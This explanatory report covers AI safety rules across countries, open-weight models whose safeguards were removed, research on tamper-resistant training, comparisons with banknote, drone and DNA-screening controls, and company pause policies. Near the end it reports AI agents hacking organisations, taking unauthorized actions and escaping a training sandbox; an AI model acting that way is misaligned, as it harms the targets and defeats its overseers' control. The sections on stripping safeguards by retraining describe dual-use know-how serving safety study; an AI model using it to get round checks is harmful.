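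Chinese and American rules also differ on matters other than censorship, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. China's rules protect adults as well as children from such dependence, while American state laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and minors. Just Security argues that the United States should regulate dependence too, without copying the rest of China's approach.

These rules are not all equally good. If a model denies a documented event, retraining it to describe the event correctly makes it more accurate, whatever any government prefers. The Chinese standard itself asks developers to improve accuracy, though "mainstream perception" is one of its criteria for judging answers. But showing that a model is more accurate would settle only factual disputes, and governments would still have to agree on who checks the facts.

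The same technique works in the other direction. A company that wanted to offer an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss to the Chinese public would probably have to retrain it to avoid the 31 risks. Chinese regulators would consider the result safer, while many Americans would consider it censored. If someone invented a way to make trained rules impossible to remove, that method would preserve a refusal to help with nerve agents, but a Chinese developer could just as easily use it to make its political rules permanent in every copy.

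## Open-weight models and the people who modify them

Perplexity could take Beijing's political rules out of R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights. Other people have removed the safeguards against crime and violence from thousands of open-weight models. Researchers are trying to build rules that others can't remove after a model is published, but their best results come from small models, and a later test has cast doubt on those results.

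### What the developer gives up

Many people who run a downloaded model offline or retrain it have ordinary reasons. A hospital may want to keep patient records off another company's servers, and a small firm may want a model trained on information about its products.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, describes what developers give up when they publish a model's weights. They permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. Anthropic was able to investigate the French advertising firm that used Claude to fill fake news sites, because the firm's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. If the firm had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen the requests.

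### Counting the modified models

The most recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese and the full lists of 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and discarded about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also misses any model whose maker does not advertise the change.

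People published about 89 newly modified models a month until late 2025, when easier tools appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

Two earlier studies counted downloads, which 10a Labs did not do. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to look for models similar to a small set of known examples.

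| Study | Date | Modified models on Hugging Face | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | 11,598, out of more than 700,000 models | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total, with no figure for 837 models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Not counted |

The average in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total. The two studies counted different sets of models, and a few popular ones can greatly change the total. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, each of the ten most popular models had at least 2.5 million downloads, while about 92 percent of models had 10,000 or fewer.

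Both totals measure downloads, not users. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who starts a fresh cloud machine each morning may download the same model every day. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and found more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Modified models would account for between 1 and 6 percent of that figure, though the counts cover different periods.

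Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19 percent for the unmodified models. His search keywords included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 models he found may have kept most of their safeguards.

It is much harder to find out what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a modified model. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that people had used modified models to make pornography, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack. That claim could be a boast, and it is hard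 to check because the developer of a downloaded model has no record of the conversation.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of a missing safeguard depends on what the model can do without it. The strongest open-weight models are less capable than the strongest closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and researchers usually express the gap as a time lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

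| Measured by | Published | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

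On AISI's 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. On a 32-step network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

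The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, and concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch's method differs from AISI's, so the two results do not show that the delay has grown. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the delay by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four months closer to eight. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models at attacking software. This also suggests that the leading closed models have a substantial advantage.

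Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. If every closed developer kept a rule against helping with cyberattacks, people without access to a closed model's full abilities would probably still get an equally strong open model within a year. AISI sees the delay as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

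An open model can be dangerous without matching the leading models. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Rules meant to survive publication

Developers have two main ways to protect a rule from people who download the model. They can train the finished model to make it harder to change with later training, or they can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

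Attempts to train models to resist modification have mostly failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained such a model on harmless encyclopaedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A hospital that adapted the model to its own records could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

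It is also hard to tell which defence is best, because researchers have tested their methods against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) is a standard set of tests meant to fix this, and it reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Developers rarely publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss, from OpenAI, as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported on hostile retraining before release.

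O'Brien and colleagues had more success by leaving material out of the training data. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some, they first filtered out documents related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the total. For the last phase of training, a less strict version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

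The researchers tested the models on biology relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with other defences.

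These results have limits. The models were small and, as O'Brien and colleagues say, not built to compete with the best models of their size. The filtered models also did well on a test that supplied a passage containing each answer, so filtering does not stop a model from learning from a document it is given. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Training the models on false biology to strengthen the filtering did not work, and often improved their scores.

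The 10,000 steps of retraining that the defence resisted were also inexpensive. They took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But retraining also requires suitable text and some skill, so a defence could still stop a casual user.

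In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or even reverse, depending on conditions unrelated to what the model knows. They also proved that the amount of information a model holds about a subject does not determine how fast it can learn the subject. Similarly, a student who has never opened a chemistry book may learn chemistry quickly. A developer therefore can't prove that a model will resist retraining just by showing that the dangerous information is missing.

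The new experiment was small, with three runs per setting and at most 293 steps per run, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. But the burden of proof has probably shifted to those who want to rely on filtering for a powerful model.

Even if filtering training data works, it suits only some rules. It may keep a model from learning how a virus spreads, but withholding knowledge would not stop a model that can write a friendly letter from writing a threatening one. Filtering could also be used for political censorship, as could any other way of making rules permanent.

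### Who else could act

If a rule can't reliably survive publication, someone has to act before the weights are public or limit what happens afterwards. The publisher has the most control. In a staged release, it first offers the model only on its own servers, observes how people misuse it, and tests how the model would behave after hostile retraining before deciding whether to publish the weights. It could also publish only a smaller model, or require people to apply for access. But an application form controls only downloads from the publisher's own page. Sokhansanj notes that other people who host a copy may not require a login.

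Staged release also doesn't restrain other publishers, so the weakest-link problem remains. It is harder to solve because the publishers are in different countries. By 10a Labs' count, 38 percent of the modified models and related files come from Chinese originals and 57 percent from Western ones, so neither the United States nor China could stop the supply by regulating only its own developers.

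The next possible gatekeeper is the hosting site. Hugging Face, which the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026, could refuse to host modified models or remove them when someone reports them. This looks promising because three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies. Most people who modify models have published only one, so acting against three of them would affect far fewer copies than acting against those three accounts.

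But one of those three accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that its models are still in circulation. Other accounts and sites hold copies. Of the 1,643 programs on GitHub, 43 percent mention Ollama, a separate service for easily downloading and running models, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Even if every site cooperated, none could delete the copies already on people's computers.

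A hosting site would also have to decide which models to remove. It could easily search for a label such as "uncensored", but uploaders could just as easily leave the label off. Removing every model with the label would also remove those that researchers need to study how safeguards fail, and models like R1 1776, whose makers objected to the original rules. Nvidia might not want strict policies either, since it sells the chips people use to run and retrain open models.

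A cloud provider could refuse to offer modified models to the public, and most seem to do so already. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. At least one company sells access to models with their safeguards removed, according to 10a Labs. Stopping a customer from running a modified model on a privately rented machine is harder, because the provider would have to inspect the customer's files to know which model is running.

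Most modified models don't need a cloud provider. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, and more than half of the models came in a format designed for such machines. The largest open models may need data-centre equipment, which gives cloud providers some control over the most dangerous ones. That control may not last long, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

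The remaining option is to hold whoever modifies a model responsible. The European ban on sexual deepfakes moves in this direction, because it does not require the original provider to anticipate a "significant technical modification". American lawmakers disagree over whether legal duties should cover small custom models. Such laws can reach a company that sells a modified model, but they are much less useful against someone who publishes one under a false name.

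### Whether to publish at all

One argument for publishing weights is that it allows independent scrutiny. Rosati and colleagues could check the claims in *Deep Ignorance* only because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, also relies on them for some of its safety research. A closed developer could instead give selected researchers access to its weights, but it would then be choosing its own critics. The *Deep Ignorance* models are small and weak, though, so their usefulness is a better argument for publishing similar models than for publishing the most capable ones.

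Openness also brings competition. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. V4-Pro did not get as far, but many users don't need the best model.

Published weights also reduce dependence on a few firms. A government or business with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw the model, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might do with Claude. But the supplier can't repair the copy either, so a faulty safeguard stays faulty unless the owner fixes it.

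Supporters of openness also argue that one more published model adds little risk, because people with bad intentions already have search engines, libraries, earlier open models and closed models that they can trick with clever wording. O'Brien and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that where a model needs a search tool to find dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. The argument is right for most releases, because a model weaker than those already available gives nobody a new ability, and keeping it private would achieve nothing.

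The argument is much weaker for the strongest open model at any given time, because that model can do things no earlier open model could. Closed models are an imperfect substitute for it, because the best of them resist jailbreaks better, as the American tests of DeepSeek suggested, and their developers can ban a user who keeps trying. The comparison with a search engine also becomes weaker as models improve, because the models in AISI's tests carried out many of the steps of breaking into a network themselves, while a search engine can find an article about how to do it.

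Small additions to risk also accumulate. If each of ten releases makes some attack 5 percent easier than the release before it, the attack ends up 63 percent easier than at the start. Yet each publisher could truthfully say that its own model added only 5 percent.

AISI does not propose banning open weights. It argues that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. However, each developer decides for itself when a model has become too dangerous to publish, so the one with the most optimistic estimate of the risk publishes first. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. A developer can't recall a model it was wrong to publish, though it can still release one it was wrong to hold back.

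## Built-in limits on banknote copying, drone flights and DNA orders

Companies in other industries have also built limits into what they sell. The major makers of inkjet printers agreed to stop people copying banknotes, apparently without any law requiring it. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, blocked its drones from flying near airports but later removed the restriction. Some companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, but many competitors don't visibly do so.

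### Banknotes

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a group to study the threat from colour copiers and scanners, according to the trade publication Currency News. In May 2000 the banks' governors authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2004) announced the system in March 2004, when several leading hardware and software makers had already adopted it.

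The central banks put a digital watermark, a pattern that software can find, into the artwork of their notes, and they also supply the technology that detects it. A copier or image editor with the detector will not process a picture of a protected note. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which runs the system, lists 32 central banks and note-printing authorities as members, while Currency News counts 35 central banks.

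The group avoided publicity. GCN (2004), a magazine about government technology, reported that Adobe had put the detector in its image editor Photoshop and that the group had asked the company not to publicise this. Other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers already had the technology. A confidential draft, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (November 2008), says that all the world's major inkjet printer manufacturers were taking part and adding the measures over time. It also tells companies to make no other comment about any manufacturer, which makes a full list of products with the detector hard to compile.

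Both the BIS announcement and the 2008 draft describe participation as voluntary, which suggests that no law required it. Free image editors such as GIMP appear to lack the detector. Adding it would achieve little, because anyone could delete it from the source code.

The limit on copying banknotes probably spread because it put little burden on manufacturers. Central banks had paid to develop the technology, and CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says customers will notice no difference in performance. A printer maker would gain neither time nor customers by leaving out the detector, so it has little reason to do so even if it doesn't trust its competitors to include it.

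The law on reproducing currency varies between countries, but the detector responds to the watermark whatever the user intends. It can therefore block a designer who has a lawful reason to use the picture.

The gaps also do limited damage. Someone who prepares a fake note in a free editor still has to print it, perhaps on a machine with the detector, and then persuade a shop to accept it. CBCDG describes the overall economic losses from counterfeiting as generally limited. A rule like this can be worthwhile even if it is far from universal.

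### Drones

DJI put a geofence, a virtual boundary, around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas. When it came near one, it warned the pilot through an app and would not enter, according to Fortune (2015). In December 2015 DJI began a mandatory update for drones in the United States and Europe. It was also working with a mapping company to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during matches.

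No regulator had ordered DJI to build flight limits into its drones, and DJI didn't need its competitors to agree. It made so many of the world's consumer drones that its decision alone put the limits into a large share of them.

DJI removed the rule just as easily, starting in the European Union in 2024 and continuing in the United States on 13 January 2025, according to DJI (2025). It replaced the American no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data. Pilots now see a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly, even near airports, power plants and the White House. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that more EU countries would follow.

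DJI argued that regulators had been able to make geofencing compulsory for over a decade and had chosen other measures instead. These included automated approval for flights near airports, better training, and Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier, much like a number plate. DJI also said that the change gave control back to pilots, that there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, and that geofencing had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool".

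That last claim is hard to reconcile with drones that were programmed not to enter restricted airspace. The European evidence is also limited, because it covers about a year at most, and serious drone accidents are rare enough that a year of data might show little. DJI's argument about regulators is stronger. As long as the geofence was voluntary, DJI was doing part of an aviation authority's job and receiving the complaints from pilots who had permission to fly.

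Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a dangerous flight but, unlike a geofence, doesn't prevent the flight. Pilots can also turn it off on drones under 250 grams. A week before DJI removed its geofence in the United States, one of its drones of that size damaged a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, and the plane was grounded for a time. The accident therefore isn't evidence that removing the geofence was a mistake, but it does suggest that the old system had gaps too.

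### DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders and customers. Members compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

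Screening of DNA orders is part of the seller's service, like a filter on a chatbot developer's servers, so the customer can't access it or switch it off. But the customer can go to another company.

The consortium's often-quoted market share of 80 percent is only a rough estimate. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, used the figure for the five founding companies' share of all synthesised genes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, later gave the same figure for the whole consortium, which had 23 members by 2022. The organisation concluded that about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

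The consortium's share of companies is far smaller than its share of sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Much of Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America has no explicit requirement to screen, although the large Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke have joined the consortium. A determined buyer needs to find only one company that doesn't screen, so the number of such companies matters more than their sales.

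Even consortium members can fail to stop a dangerous order. A company has to show that it can screen orders when it joins, but the consortium doesn't test it again. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Making every company in the world join the consortium would therefore not have solved the problem.

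Screening also costs far more than a banknote detector. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the order. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* makes the more general point that companies pay for screening while the whole of society benefits. DNA companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

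Gammack therefore wants a law that makes everyone screen. His company would benefit, since its cheaper competitors would have to pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also support compulsory screening but warn that large companies can comply more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition. Making screening cheaper would reduce that risk. *Closing the implementation gap* describes free, open-source screening software from an international biosecurity organisation, which a small company could use instead of building its own.

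### Benchtop machines and new laws

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order, just as no provider sees what a user does with a downloaded AI model. The United States published a policy on 5 November 2026 that tries to build the screening rule into the machine. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline use under approved conditions.

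The policy applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that many machines already in use could still be misused (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins.

American, European and British rules differ mainly in whom they bind:

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
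|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Executive policy of November 2026 | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Guidance of October 2024 |
| Status | Full force in October 2027 | Still a proposal in October 2026; adoption expected in 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who has to follow it | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, who can buy only from certified suppliers | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Nobody, though it addresses all suppliers and users |
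| Benchtop machines | New ones must refuse unauthorised jobs | Must have screening built in | Covered by the guidance |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue | None |

The American policy has the strongest checks. NIST, the national standards institute, will verify the screening tools and try to defeat them, which the consortium never did systematically. But Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get the money to do this quickly. A future president could also revise the policy.

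Its biggest gap is privately funded research. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier could screen orders only from its federally funded customers, just as X applied one of its restrictions on Grok only in countries where the law required it. Two bills in Congress would extend compulsory screening to the private market.

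Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could spread without a treaty because Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think requiring screening for access to that market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate assumes a rule covering all American buyers, but the November policy is narrower. The argument also has the same weakness as the Brussels effect, because a company could screen only its American orders.

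In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It is easy for them to support a rule for another industry, but they have a serious reason to want this one. A person who gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot still has to obtain the material, so a single AI model without safeguards would be less dangerous if DNA companies reliably stopped dangerous orders. Gronvall's caution still applies, since a pathogen can be altered without ordering DNA.

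### How AI compares

| Condition | Banknotes | Drones | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | A few large printer and software companies, and many small ones | One dominant company | More than 700, though a few large ones make most of the sales |
| Cost of the rule | Very low | Upkeep of maps, and complaints from pilots | Staff time, delays and lost orders |
| Who wants it broken | Counterfeiters, and some designers with lawful reasons | Pilots who want to fly in a restricted area | Very few people, but possibly very dangerous ones |
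| Can users remove it? | They can switch to a program without it | DJI controlled the software, and then removed the refusal itself | Not from a supplier's service; a benchtop machine is in the user's hands |
| Who checks? | Central banks work with the manufacturers | DJI | The consortium, once; NIST under the new American policy |
| What it has to recognise | A watermark | A position on a map | Similarity to a known dangerous sequence |

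There are about as many frontier model developers as large printer makers, and none of them can settle a question for the whole industry as DJI once did. The people who modify open-weight models are more like the hundreds of small DNA companies, but they are more numerous and need much less equipment.

The cost of an AI rule depends on what it forbids. Refusing to explain nerve agents costs a developer about as little as the banknote detector costs a manufacturer. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance cost it the Pentagon's business, which was much more than DNA screening has cost any one supplier. Central banks also gave manufacturers a finished detector. Governments could similarly pay for a classifier that recognises one narrow danger and let every AI developer use it, though it would help only with models run on developers' own servers.

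AI differs most from the other technologies in who wants the limits removed. Hardly anyone wants smallpox DNA, and few ordinary customers ask DNA suppliers to stop screening. But many people want a chatbot that refuses less, often because one has refused a harmless question. They create demand for modified models, which a much smaller number of dangerous people can also download.

Open-weight models are harder to control than any product in the table because users can remove rules from published weights. The manufacturer of a benchtop DNA synthesizer designs the hardware and software together, so it can make the machine require a screener's approval before each job. Published weights run on ordinary computers, which don't require approval. A similar requirement for AI would have to be built into the chips, so chip makers would have to cooperate as well as developers.

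Checking an AI rule is more like checking a DNA company than checking a printer, because an inspector can send the AI system or the company a forbidden request and see what happens. In the influenza test, most of the consortium members tested shipped the fragments despite having promised to screen orders. But a chatbot that refuses one wording of a request may accept another, so an inspector has to try many, and the developer can change the model the next day.

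The three older rules also apply to things that are much easier to recognise. A printer detects a mark that central banks add to banknotes for this purpose, and a drone needs only its position and a map. DNA screening is already harder, and Gammack expects it to become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences that work like known toxins but look different. Rules for chatbots often depend on what the user intends, and the French advertising firm's requests contained no watermark for Claude to detect.

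## Company pauses, shared pledges and antitrust law

Printer makers could all install the same limit because it cost them almost nothing. In 2026 AI companies argued about slowing down, which would cost them much more. A pause gives a developer time to build embedded safety rules and test them before a more capable model exists. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused or delayed work during the year, but neither could make a rival do the same. American antitrust law also limits what rivals may promise one another.

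### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the promise also covered releasing models. Anthropic still called the promise "a public commitment" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

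The promise applied whatever rivals did, but Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it if they didn't make similar commitments, and it did so in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer stopped and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

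The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's plan, whatever rivals do | What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep classifiers at least as strong as the current ones, control access, and look for jailbreaks | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
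| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply the same protections to more uses | Safeguards and security that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to beat reliably |
| Speed up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one | Log all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports that an outsider reviews | A strong argument that even a leading state or the company's own chief executive could not misuse the model, and that it has no dangerous goals |

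Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, so the embedded safety rules against known weapons don't depend on rivals. The most demanding protections do, because Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI as advanced as that in the last row.

Anthropic's promise to pause also became conditional. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An appendix adds promises that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in the version that took effect on 8 July.

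Pausing only with a significant lead makes commercial sense, because a company that is far ahead can stop for a while without losing first place. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, pauses that depend on such a lead will be rare.

Anthropic reasonably worries that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front, but its old promise to pause was most valuable in a close race, and the new promise lapses then. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026, the company's log of changes to the policy), but the policy requires very few pauses.

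The same log shows how hard it is for a company to hold itself to such a policy. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so depended increasingly on judgment.

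OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its decision to adopt the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

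OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something, while Anthropic's depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. OpenAI's is easier for outsiders to check because releases are visible and few people can measure a company's lead. All three companies make part of their own caution depend on that of other developers. One company's clause could also trigger another's. If Google relaxed a safeguard because others had not adopted it, Google's next model could become the release that lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards.

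### What each company promised in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-funded leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever continued. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

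In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. There were 1,134 signatories, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026).

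Incidents involving their own models then gave the companies more urgent reasons. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents, starting with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Similar disclosures followed from Meta in August and Google in September.

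Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. By then it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

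In each of these pauses, the company stopped work that had gone wrong, fixed what it could and restarted. A joint slowdown would have companies hold back even when nothing had gone wrong. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised that idea at a staff meeting and hoped to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

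On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with employee-like access who check safety work. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek cooperation on safety with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that day that they agreed. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

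Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

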